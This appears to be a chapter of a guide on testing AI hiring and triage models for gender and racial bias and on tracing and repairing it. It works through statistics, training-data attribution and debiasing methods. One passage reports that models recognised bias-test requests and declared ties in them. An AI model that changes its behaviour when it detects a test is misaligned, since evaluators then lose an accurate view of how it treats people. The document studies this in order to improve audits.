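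A more serious objection is that a small, consistent disadvantage barely changes the flip rate. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show this for a model whose answers vary at random. Suppose a borderline CV has a 60% chance of acceptance under a man's name and 50% under a woman's. Two runs under the man's name will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, and two under the woman's name 50% of the time, so the average noise is 49%. One run under each name will disagree 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. In general, the expected flip rate is the average noise plus the square of the difference in probability, here 0.1² = 0.01. The ten-point disadvantage therefore adds only one point to the flip rate, but among 1,000 such women it would mean 100 fewer acceptances. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a flip rate no higher than the noise isn't evidence of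 fairness.

Their measurements suggest the noise is often large. Six models ran the same invented medical cases repeatedly with nothing changed, and the share of paired runs that disagreed ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. One model's rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs. A tester therefore needs to measure the noise separately for each model and each kind of decision.

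A gender bias can be hard to see from flip rates alone, as a study of hospital triage shows. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had models rate the urgency of 9,346 emergency cases, built from real patient records with invented names. Changing only the patient's gender flipped 11.0% of DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings. Replacing the name with another of the same gender and race, which should not affect the rating, flipped 9.9%. The flips after a name change were almost evenly balanced, but those after a gender change went against women 1.57 times as often as against men (roughly 630 flips to 400). Another model, Nemotron-3-Super, flipped 43.8% of its ratings when both name and gender changed, but these flips were close to balanced and went slightly more often against men.

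The supermarket's team can use McNemar's test to check whether the flips tend to go in one direction. The test doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it works on closed models. It uses only the pairs that flipped. If the name has no consistent effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way. Suppose 14 of the team's 18 flips went against women and four went in their favour. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the 16 flips from paraphrasing split eight and eight, the team would have reasonable evidence of bias against women, even though the two flip rates were nearly the same.

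A test of direction can miss bias when opposite effects cancel. A screener that favours men for warehouse jobs and women for customer service, for example, might show no overall direction. The team should therefore report both the direction of the flips and the flip rates beside their paraphrase baseline, separately for each type of job if it has enough CVs. It still needs several names per group, because paraphrases would not reveal an effect peculiar to one name.

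### Significance, size and harm

A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no effect, not how large the effect is. With enough pairs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The shift in the biographies was highly significant but moderate, at half a unit of log-odds. The shift for Black people in the Llama re-analysis was twice as large but not significant.

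*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) lists 52 biases detected in language models' decisions, with effects ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaging 3.4. For 17 of the 52, the 95% confidence interval around the effect included zero, so even the direction of the effect remained uncertain.

How much a gap of 3.4 points matters depends on the decision the tool informs. If 8,000 of the supermarket's 20,000 applicants a year are women, a disadvantage of 3.4 points would keep about 270 women's CVs from a recruiter. The same gap in a tool that suggests interview times might harm nobody. The number of unfavourable outputs also doesn't measure how many people were harmed. Young and Matthews warn that their triage figures record disagreements between a model's own ratings, since nobody established which rating was right or followed what happened to patients as a result. The people responsible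 for the supermarket's specification should decide how large a gap matters before they see the results, because a statistical test can't determine this.

### When a test finds nothing

A test may find no significant difference because the model treats the groups alike or because there were too few cases to detect a difference. Calculating the smallest effect the test was likely to detect helps the team distinguish between these explanations. For paired tests, a standard formula is 2.8 × s ÷ √n, where n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences. The test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5% significance level. If about a tenth of decisions flip, s is about 0.32, so a test with 200 pairs can reliably detect only a net disadvantage of about six percentage points or more. To detect 3.4 points, the team would need nearly 700 pairs.

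Some tests have too few cases to detect any bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used six invented patients in an early part of the work. With six cases, the smallest p-value that a test on whole cases can produce is 2 ÷ 64, or 0.031, which is too large to remain significant after correction for the seven comparisons made. The researchers pointed this out and relied mainly on 50 other cases written by a clinician. They ran these and the original six on 17 models, some in several configurations, and none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction.

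Young and Matthews then tested for equivalence, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin, calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Every difference in pain ratings was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and 237 of 238 were within a quarter of a point on the clinician's cases. This is good evidence that the models rated the groups' pain alike in these written cases. For opioid prescriptions, the early part of the study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points, so they describe those results as "no detected difference, not proof of none".

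Another safeguard is to plant a bias of known size in the results and see whether the analysis recovers it, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) do in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. When they planted a gap of 0.50 in the triage rankings, they measured 0.48. But they could not distinguish planted gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero, so real gaps of that size could have gone unnoticed.

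Vohra and Ravikiran also found an uninformative kind of null result. When the models ranked four copies of one application that differed only in the applicant's name, a hobby or a neighbourhood, they declared a tie every time. Asked in a separate session what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models described as such a test only 2% of the time.

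Suppose the supermarket's team fixes a margin of three percentage points in advance and repeats its test on 800 pairs. Eighty decisions flip, 42 against women and 38 in their favour. The net disadvantage to women is half a point, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.3 points in their favour to 2.3 points against them. The team can claim that changing a man's name to a woman's makes an average difference of less than three points, for CVs like these, with the names it used and the current version of the screener. It can't claim that the screener is fair to women, because the test can't detect a rule against career breaks, which would reject both versions of a CV. If the screener runs on a model that its supplier updates without notice, the team will have to keep repeating the test.

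## Tracing a difference in outputs back to the training data

The supermarket's team can learn from a counterfactual test or a gap in false rejection rates that its screener treats women worse, but not what to repair. The cause could lie in the underlying language model's pretraining text, in the examples used to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular job), or in the labels on those examples. It could also lie in the prompt or in the cut-off that turns a score into a decision, in which case changing the training data might achieve little.

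### Testing each stage separately

Suppose the team built the screener by fine-tuning an open language model on ten years of recruiters' decisions. The team prompts the model to rate each applicant's "commitment and promise" from 0 to 100, and everyone who scores above a cut-off goes to a recruiter. The team takes CVs from 500 women and 500 men whom blind reviewers judged qualified, and measures how far women's average score falls below men's. It then changes one stage at a time. The results here are invented.

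| Version tested | Women's average shortfall, in points |
|---|---|
| Full screener | 6 |
| Pretrained model with the same prompt and no fine-tuning | 1 |
| Screener fine-tuned on the same CVs with new labels from blind reviewers | 2 |
| Full screener with a prompt that asks only about the written requirements | 5 |

The recruiters' labels seem to be the main problem, and the prompt adds a little. Relabelling ten years of CVs would be expensive, so the team could relabel a sample, then fine-tune one model on the old labels and another on the new ones. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise changed only the label in the hospital algorithm. If a pretrained model can't follow the prompt, the team can compare the probabilities it gives to "strong" and "weak" as the next word after each CV.

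The stages interact, so these figures aren't shares of a fixed total. The same recruiters' decisions might produce a gap of three points in a different pretrained model, which could be tested by fine-tuning a second model on the same data. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that later training caused the slight preference for women and non-white candidates in their study. Comparing a model before and after that training would also test this.

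The team can check the cut-off without any training. Suppose the relabelled version gives men an average score of 60 and women 58, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A cut-off of 60 selects 50% of men and 42% of women, an impact ratio of 0.84. A cut-off of 75 selects 6.7% of men and 4.5% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The same scores satisfy the four-fifths rule only at the lower cut-off, so the team should compare average scores as well as selection rates.

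### Changing the mix and retraining

The strongest evidence that a feature of the data causes a disparity comes from changing that feature alone, retraining the model and comparing the results. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) did this with chest X-rays in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained neural networks to detect 14 conditions, including pneumonia and collapsed lung, and varied the share of women in the training set from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. They kept the number of images fixed and included the same number of cases of each disease for men and women, so that little except the sex ratio differed. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and tested the networks on men and women separately.

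The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Networks trained only on men did worse on women, and those trained only on women did worse on men. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training set, its average AUC across the diseases was significantly lower than with equal numbers of men and women. Training only on one sex did not give significantly better results for that sex than training on a balanced set. The same pattern appeared with two other network designs and in a second collection of X-rays, CheXpert.

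The sex ratio mattered, but it did not explain every gap. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same two collections, using one image per patient because some patients had more than a hundred. In the first collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), networks were better at detecting collapsed lung in men whatever the sex ratio of the training data, even when they had trained only on women. The pattern was reversed in CheXpert, whereas a biological cause should favour the same sex in both collections. Some researchers had suspected that breast tissue obscures the lungs, but cropping out the bottom two-fifths of every image did not close the gap. When Weng and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, which suggests that something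 in those images or their labels was partly responsible.

One candidate is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and which shows up on X-rays. According to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), 49.5% of men with a collapsed lung in a sample of the NIH images had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. A network that had learned to treat drains as a sign of a collapsed lung would therefore find a larger share of the men's cases. In CheXpert, drains were about equally common in men and women with a collapsed lung. But among patients without one, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain, which could cause more false alarms for men. Both differences fit the direction of the gaps that Weng and colleagues found, although this doesn't prove that their networks relied on drains.

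The demographic mix of the training data explains performance gaps for some groups but not for others. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built training sets with exact proportions of each sex and age group from a pool of 35,884 images. The gaps between the sexes came mainly from the mix, but the models did best on younger patients whether the training set leaned young, leaned old or was balanced.

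Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict when a group's share of the training data would affect a model's accuracy on that group. For each attribute, such as age, they fine-tuned a model on each of 11 equal-sized datasets, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The tasks included reading X-rays and spotting toxic comments. For some groups, accuracy did not depend on their share. A chest X-ray model, for example, was equally accurate on older patients whether or not it had been fine-tuned on any. The largest gain from raising a group's share from 0% to 100% was about 14 percentage points. Groups that were rare in pretraining, or that the model initially performed poorly on, did not consistently gain more than others.

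Alloula and colleagues explain this by looking at the list of numbers into which a pretrained model converts each image or text. What the model learns from one group carries over to another if their lists are similar, but otherwise it needs examples of both. They proved that similar lists imply low sensitivity to the mix of groups in the training data when developers retrain only the model's last layer, and their experiments found the expected correlation more generally. A team could therefore measure how much its groups' lists differ before paying to collect more data.

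### Swapping pronouns during pretraining

Retraining a language model from the start costs far more than retraining an X-ray classifier, so researchers have repeated only part of the process. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, along with the training text, the order in which the models read it, and 154 copies of each model saved during training. They took four of the models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, back to the point where 7% of the training, or 21 billion tokens, remained. They then repeated the rest with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also changed the pronouns in the last 21%.

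The study measured bias with two sets of sentences. In WinoBias, the model chooses which pronoun fits a person in a given occupation, and a score of 1 means it always picks the stereotypical one. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version. Both scores fell at every model size tested, with little loss of performance on a general language test. On WinoBias, the largest model went from picking mostly stereotypical pronouns to picking mostly anti-stereotypical ones.

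The frequency of pronouns therefore affects this kind of bias, even late in training. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. A model that always answered "her" would give the stereotypical answer for nurses and the opposite for builders. If the test had equal numbers of stereotypically female and stereotypically male jobs, that model would score 0.5, which Biderman and colleagues treat as no bias.

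Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, avoided this problem by treating male and female stereotypes separately. They worked with early versions of OLMo 2, a family of fully open models, at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They found sentences that a model understood when the pronoun matched the stereotype and misunderstood when it did not, then swapped pronouns only in training documents that mentioned the professions in those sentences. The edits affected between 4.5% and 12.1% of documents, but less than 1% of tokens. They retrained the models on the original text and on the edited text, three times each, and bias fell at both model sizes and for both kinds of stereotype. Each comparison used only 18 to 91 pairs of sentences, so the finding that bias fell is more reliable than the estimate of how much it fell.

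### Estimating influence without retraining

Each retraining experiment tests one suspicion, and a team may have thousands of records to suspect. Training data attribution covers methods that estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output. The best known uses influence functions, a tool from statistics that researchers adapted for deep learning in 2017. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the formula, written here in slightly simpler notation:

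I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z, t | A training example and a test case |
| ∇L(z) | How the model's error on z changes when each parameter changes slightly |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the parameters move when z pulls on them |
| ∇L(t)ᵀ | How the error on t responds to a change in each parameter |
| The minus sign | Training moves parameters in the direction that reduces error |

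A positive result means giving z more weight would increase the error on t, so z is harmful for that case. A negative result means z is helpful. Multiplying the result by −1/n estimates how much the error on t would change if z were removed from the n training examples. The same method works for a gap between groups. If G is men's average score minus women's, removing z changes G by about (1/n) ∇Gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

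This effect can be calculated for a model simple enough to retrain by hand. The model considers only whether a CV has a career break, and each applicant's score is the percentage of past applicants in the same group whom recruiters hired. Of 1,000 past applicants, 800 had no break and recruiters hired half of them, so the score is 50. The other 200 had a break and recruiters hired 20 of them, so the score is 10. As in the earlier example, 25% of qualified women and 5% of qualified men have had a break. Qualified women therefore average 40 points and qualified men 48, a gap of eight points, although the model isn't given anyone's sex.

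Removing one rejected applicant with a career break raises the score for breaks by about 10 ÷ 200, or 0.05 points. Because breaks are 20 percentage points more common among women, the gap shrinks by a fifth of that, or 0.01 points. Removing a hired applicant with a break lowers the score for breaks by about 90 ÷ 200, or 0.45 points, and widens the gap by 0.09 points. The team can add up these effects for each office that made the decisions.

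| Records removed | Number | Hired | Sum of estimated effects on the gap | Real effect after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office, career break | 100 | 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Regional offices, career break | 100 | 20 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Head office, no break | 400 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Regional offices, no break | 400 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The sums correctly show that head office's decisions about career breaks are the source to investigate. But the real effect of removing those decisions is twice the estimate, because the formula describes small changes and this removes half of all the records with a break. For a single record, the estimate is almost exact. Influence scores are therefore better for ranking possible sources of the difference than for predicting the effect of removing a large group of harmful examples.

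In a neural network, the curvature is a table with one row and one column for each parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, the table would have a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the error, which is rarely true of neural networks.

Datamodels avoid these assumptions by retraining many times. A team trains hundreds or thousands of models, each on a random subset of the data, and notes which examples each model saw and what it produced. It then fits a regression:

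gap ≈ w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ estimates how much that example adds to the gap. The supermarket could treat all of one recruiter's decisions as a single example. With 20 recruiters it would need only 20 weights, and a few hundred runs of a small model might be enough. For a large language model, even one extra run may be too expensive.

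TRAK is an approximation that takes less computation. Using one or a few trained models, it calculates each training example's gradient, the ∇L(z) in the formula above. It then compresses the gradient into a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries, and treats the model's output as a linear function of its parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to explain what models have learned, covers TRAK alongside datamodels.

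The simplest alternative is to search the training text for relevant passages, but this can miss a lot. Nadkarni and colleagues tested it with facts such as Paris being the capital of France. For a stretch of training, they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact. The models still did 31 to 67 percentage points better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer.

### How reliable the estimates are

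Training usually starts from random parameters and presents the examples in a random order, so the same data can yield different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should predict how the data changes the range of models that training might produce. In one of their small examples, removing a single data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. If removing data had this effect on a hiring model, the decision about an applicant would depend heavily on which training run produced the employer's model.

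Training is still partly random even when researchers fix the starting point and the order. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated identical stretches of training and got different results, which they attributed to splitting the work across several processors. A single retrained model is therefore weak evidence. If the gap between men and women typically varies by one point from run to run, the supermarket would need about 16 runs on each dataset to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change.

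The estimates can also be wrong because the formula doesn't match the way developers trained the model. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow an example's effect through each step of training. These methods used a formula for a simple way of updating the parameters, but developers train most modern models with a more complicated one called AdamW. Deng and colleagues wrote a version for AdamW and compared both versions' estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one training step. The table gives some of the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect ranking of the examples. The learning rate is the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters.

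| Model | Learning rate | Old formula | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network reading handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| The same | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The same | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped every time, but the ranking could still be either useful or close to random depending on a routine choice such as the learning rate. A team that plans to act on influence scores should first leave out a few high-scoring and low-scoring groups, retrain, and check whether the gap moves as predicted.

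Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. Most methods go through the whole training set again after training ends. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes software that saves compressed gradients during fine-tuning. This added 2.6% to the training time of a model with 1 billion parameters, compared with 10.7% for the best existing tool. With 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%.

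Attribution is becoming practical for models on which few people have the computing power to check the quality of the scores, since checking still takes hundreds of retraining runs. Nautiyal could do this only for a tiny language model, on which the new software matched the existing tool. On a model with 160 million parameters, no method's results could be distinguished from noise. When he planted wrong labels in the data, attribution was no better at finding them than simpler checks, such as looking for examples with unusually large gradients.

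Researchers have proposed using attribution to find the sources of social bias, but the reliability tests described here did not examine gaps between groups of people. They used digits, Wikipedia text and similar material. Biderman and colleagues suggested in 2023 that their saved models could help researchers estimate which training examples encode a bias. One of the earlier studies they cited concerned word embeddings, which represent single words as lists of numbers and are far simpler than a language model. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, researchers have used influence functions on a language model with 52 billion parameters, but they did so to study how it generalises. The pronoun experiments are better evidence on gender bias in language models, though they only covered models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

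### When outsiders can't see the data

All these methods require the training data, which outsiders can't get for most commercial language models. Repeating part of pretraining also requires saved copies of the model, the order of the training text and the internal state of the training software. Releasing a model's final parameters, as the developers of many "open" models do, is not enough. Nadkarni and colleagues could run their experiment only because OLMo's developers had published all of this.

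A customer can still narrow down the cause. If the supermarket rents a model from a supplier and fine-tunes it, it controls the recruiters' labels, the prompt and the cut-off, and can test each one. If women still score a point lower with fair labels and a neutral prompt, the supplier's model is the likely source. The supermarket can't tell whether the cause is the pretraining text, a filter or later training, so it can only ask the supplier, change models or try to compensate with its own data. An outside auditor without access to the supermarket's records couldn't even separate the supplier's contribution from the recruiters'.

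## Changing the data and checking that the change worked

Once the supermarket's team knows where its screener's bias comes from, it can choose a remedy. Each common remedy corrects one kind of fault and may have no effect on the others.

| Fault | Remedy | When it won't help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few records of a group | Collect more | The new records carry the same biased labels as the old ones |
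| A group has fewer favourable labels than it should | Reweight or resample | The model penalises something else that is common in the group |
| The label measures the wrong thing | Change the label | Nobody has recorded anything better |
| The model has linked names or pronouns to an outcome | Add counterfactual copies | The bias works through details that the copies leave alone |
| Some records do far more harm than others | Remove them | Nearly all the records share the fault |

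Collecting records can be expensive, so the team should first estimate the benefit. It can train one model on half of a group's records and another on all of them. If the second is hardly more accurate for that group, more records will probably add little. Changing the label remedied the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness, and blind relabelling would solve most of the supermarket's problem too.

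### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps every record and every label but gives some records more influence in training. The formula is

weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

The ratio is the frequency a combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. Suppose an employer's records show that it hired 400 of 800 male applicants (group A) and 40 of 200 female applicants (group B), or 44% of all applicants.

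| Records | Number | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 400 | 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.352 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 352 |
| A, rejected | 400 | 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.448 | 0.40 | 1.12 | 448 |
| B, hired | 40 | 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.088 | 0.04 | 2.2 | 88 |
| B, rejected | 160 | 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.112 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 112 |

An error on a hired woman's record now counts 2.2 times as much as before. In the weighted data, the employer hired 352 of 800 men and 88 of 200 women, which is 44% of each. Resampling gives much the same result by drawing a new set of 1,000 records in these proportions, so each hired woman appears about 2.2 times on average. With either method, everything the model learns about hired women still comes from the same 40 people.

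The formula assumes that the employer should have hired men and women at the same rate, an assumption that somebody has to justify. It also doesn't correct individual mistakes. A qualified woman whom the recruiters turned down still has the label "rejected", only with less weight.

Balanced data can still produce a biased model. Suppose 40 of the men and 80 of the women had a career break, and the employer hired four of those men and four of those women. A simple model looks only at whether each applicant had a career break, and scores them by the percentage of people with the same career-break status whom the employer hired.

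| Training data | Score without a break | Score with a break | Men's average | Women's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 | 7 | 47 | 32 |
| Reweighted by sex | 48 | 12 | 46 | 33 |

Reweighting narrows the score gap between men and women from 15 points to 13, but it changes no decisions at any cut-off between 12 and 47, because the model still rejects everyone with a career break. Calculating the weights by career break instead of sex would give everyone a score of 44 and close the gap, but the team would have to know that career breaks were the problem.

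### Counterfactual copies

Counterfactual data augmentation adds an edited copy of each training example, with the personal attribute swapped and the label unchanged. For Gary Miller's successful application, the team adds one from Emily Miller, also marked "hired". Doing this for all 1,000 records produces 1,000 men's CVs and 1,000 women's CVs, with 440 hired in each set. A woman's name then no longer predicts rejection, so training no longer rewards the model for scoring women's CVs lower.

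The copies don't change the score for a career break, which stays at 7 because each CV with a break now appears twice with the same label. As a result, the real women in the file still average 15 points less than the men. A team that checked its work only by swapping names would miss this gap and conclude that the change had fully worked.

Swapping can also create false examples. For instance, changing a patient's sex in a medical record may make the diagnosis wrong. The pronoun experiments on the Pythia and OLMo models used a related method, replacing the original words instead of adding swapped copies.

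### Removing the most harmful examples

Training data attribution can also guide a repair. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, find the training examples that most reduce a model's accuracy on the groups where it does worst, then delete them and retrain the model. In one test, a model must classify photographs of celebrities as young or old. Old men and young women outnumber old women and young men by four to one, so the model learns to use sex as a clue to age. Its accuracy is only 56.7% on the group where it does worst.

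D3M needs to know people's groups only in a small validation set, which the model does not train on. For each training image, it uses TRAK to estimate how much that image raises or lowers the model's confidence in the right answer for each validation image. It averages these effects within each group, then combines the groups into one score:

Aᵢ = Σ exp(L_g) × τ_g,i ÷ Σ exp(L_g)

Here τ_g,i is the average effect of training image i on group g, and L_g is the model's average error on that group, so groups with larger errors get more weight. With two groups whose errors are 1.0 and 0.5, the formula gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38. An image that lowers the first group's results by 0.03 and raises the second's by 0.02 scores 0.62 × (−0.03) + 0.38 × 0.02, or about −0.011. D3M removes every image with a negative score.

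The table compares D3M with two ways of balancing the groups. One discards records until all the groups are the same size, and the other draws equally from each group during training. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers for the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Task | No correction | Discarding records | Drawing equally | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this face young or old? | 56.7 | 68.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
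| Is this person blond? | 45.9 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Is this a land bird or a water bird? | 57.9 | 85.5 | 81.2 | 87.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 76.0 |

Balancing worked well on the images but barely at all on the sentences, where the misleading clue was the presence of words such as "not". Balancing by discarding records also meant deleting 30,000 of the 50,000 photographs in the age task, whereas D3M needed to delete only about 10,000. Many of the photographs with the worst scores had labelling errors, such as confusion between platinum blond and grey hair, so the scores are also useful for deciding which records to inspect.

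The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Jain and colleagues note that people typically run TRAK on about 100 models, each trained on half of the data, which is infeasible for a large language model. Their tests covered classification tasks, only two of which involved people.

### Instructions in the prompt

A company that rents a model from a supplier can't change the model's training data. The easiest fix is to add an instruction to ignore race and sex, and early tests suggested this was enough. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still worked under more realistic conditions. They gave language models real CVs from the information technology sector, under names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Each prompt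 included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

The instructions worked with a simple prompt. In the four open models Karvonen and Marks tested, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by no more than about two percentage points. They then added to the prompt an employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity taken from Meta's careers page made little difference.

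The effects of small changes to the prompt were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The bias did not show in their explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, without ever mentioning race or sex in its reasoning.

These models are now several generations old, and a newer one may follow such instructions more reliably. But the supermarket's team can't tell that from a test with a bare prompt. It has to run its counterfactual test with the prompt its recruiters will use, and rerun it whenever someone edits that prompt.

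### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changes inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of these numbers. Shifting the activations along that direction makes later layers process the text as more male or more female.

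The method has three steps, repeated for race and for gender at every layer:

1. Run the model on texts about the two groups, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, the difference gives the direction, *u*.
2. Work out where each group's average lies along this direction, and take the midpoint, *b*.
3. When the model reads a new CV, move each token's activations, *v*, to the midpoint along that direction and leave everything else alone.

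The last step has a short formula:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If the average for texts about men is 3 and the average for women is 1, the midpoint is 2. Tokens at 3.4 and 0.7 would both move to 2. The rest of the model then has much less information about the applicant's sex. Moving tokens to the midpoint proved safer than moving them to zero, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

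In the realistic tests, the edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually to less than one. It also worked on CVs that gave no name but mentioned an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using a separate set of invented texts, so the edit was not fitted to these CVs. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point for two of the models, but by 1.1 points for the larger Gemma-3 model and 3.7 for the smaller one.

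The edit requires access to the model's internals, so a customer can't apply it to a closed commercial model. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description. Like other name-swapping tests, it could not detect a rule against career breaks.

### Training a model to treat both versions alike

Developers can also build the correction into training. The later stages of training often use a reward model, a second model that scores answers by what people prefer, and adjust the main model to produce higher-scoring answers. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, show that this stage can add bias even if the earlier training examples were clean. They fine-tuned a small language model (4 billion parameters) on 10,000 prompts whose conversations never referred to a person.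 The resulting model was nearly free of bias on their tests but not very helpful. A thousand steps of ordinary training with a reward model made it more helpful but also more biased. The added bias came partly from the reward model, which tended to give the same answer a higher score if the prompt described a white person or a man.

To counter this, Demir and colleagues assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. For the pairs where it shouldn't, they tried four ways of rewarding equal treatment. The most successful compares the quality of the answers instead of their wording. Suppose the answers to a woman's question average a score of 7, and the answers to the same question from a man average 8. The man may be getting better advice, or the reward model may score answers higher when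 a prompt mentions a man. To find out which, the software rewrites the man's answers to refer to a woman and scores them again under the woman's prompt. If they now average 7, the advice is equally good, but if they still average 8, the woman is getting worse advice, and training adjusts the model to narrow the gap.

Three other language models scored the answers for differences in substance and tone, assumptions about the person's abilities, and needless remarks about race or gender. They rated this method highest overall and ordinary training lowest on every criterion. A stricter method, which trained the model to favour the same next word for both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but noticeably worse in free writing, where the model inserted needless demographic phrases. A team whose model writes feedback to applicants would therefore need to test the feedback as well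 as the decisions.

All four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none kept the model as unbiased as it was before the reward stage. The experiment used one small model and relied on AI judges, so a developer of a much larger model would need to repeat it.

### Checks to repeat after every change

A team that tries many repairs and keeps the best one will tend to overestimate how well it works. Say the team builds ten versions of its screener, all with a true gap of five points between men and women, and each measurement is typically off by two points in either direction. The best of the ten will appear to have a gap of about two points, purely by luck. The same can happen when a company retrains a model until it passes a threshold. The team should therefore divide its records into three parts before it starts, using one to train the model, one to choose between repairs and one to test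 the final choice. If it keeps trying new repairs after seeing results from the third part, that part is no longer a fair test.

Measuring only the gap can also hide levelling down, which achieves equality by treating the better-off group worse. In the supermarket's quarterly figures, the screener wrongly rejected 100 of 400 qualified women (25%) and 100 of 600 qualified men (17%). Rejecting another 50 qualified men would bring both rates to 25% and close the gap without helping any women. Demir and colleagues' method could in principle level down too, because it lowers the rewards for the better answers as well as raising those for the worse ones. When they checked separate prompts that mentioned no group, the average reward was about as high as with ordinary training.

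A repair can also improve a group's average while harming some of its members. Suppose reweighting cuts wrongful rejections among 400 qualified women from 100 to 72, so the rate falls from 25% to 18%. Among the 320 women under 40, wrongful rejections fall from 80 to 44, but among the 80 older women they rise from 20 to 28, which raises the older women's rate from 25% to 35%.

After each change, the team should do the following on records that played no part in the repair:

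1. Calculate the false rejection rate and the selection rate for every group, and compare each with its earlier value as well as with the other groups.
2. Do the same for combinations such as older women, and for groups that the repair was not meant to help.
3. Repeat the counterfactual test with new names, the real prompt and a paraphrase baseline.
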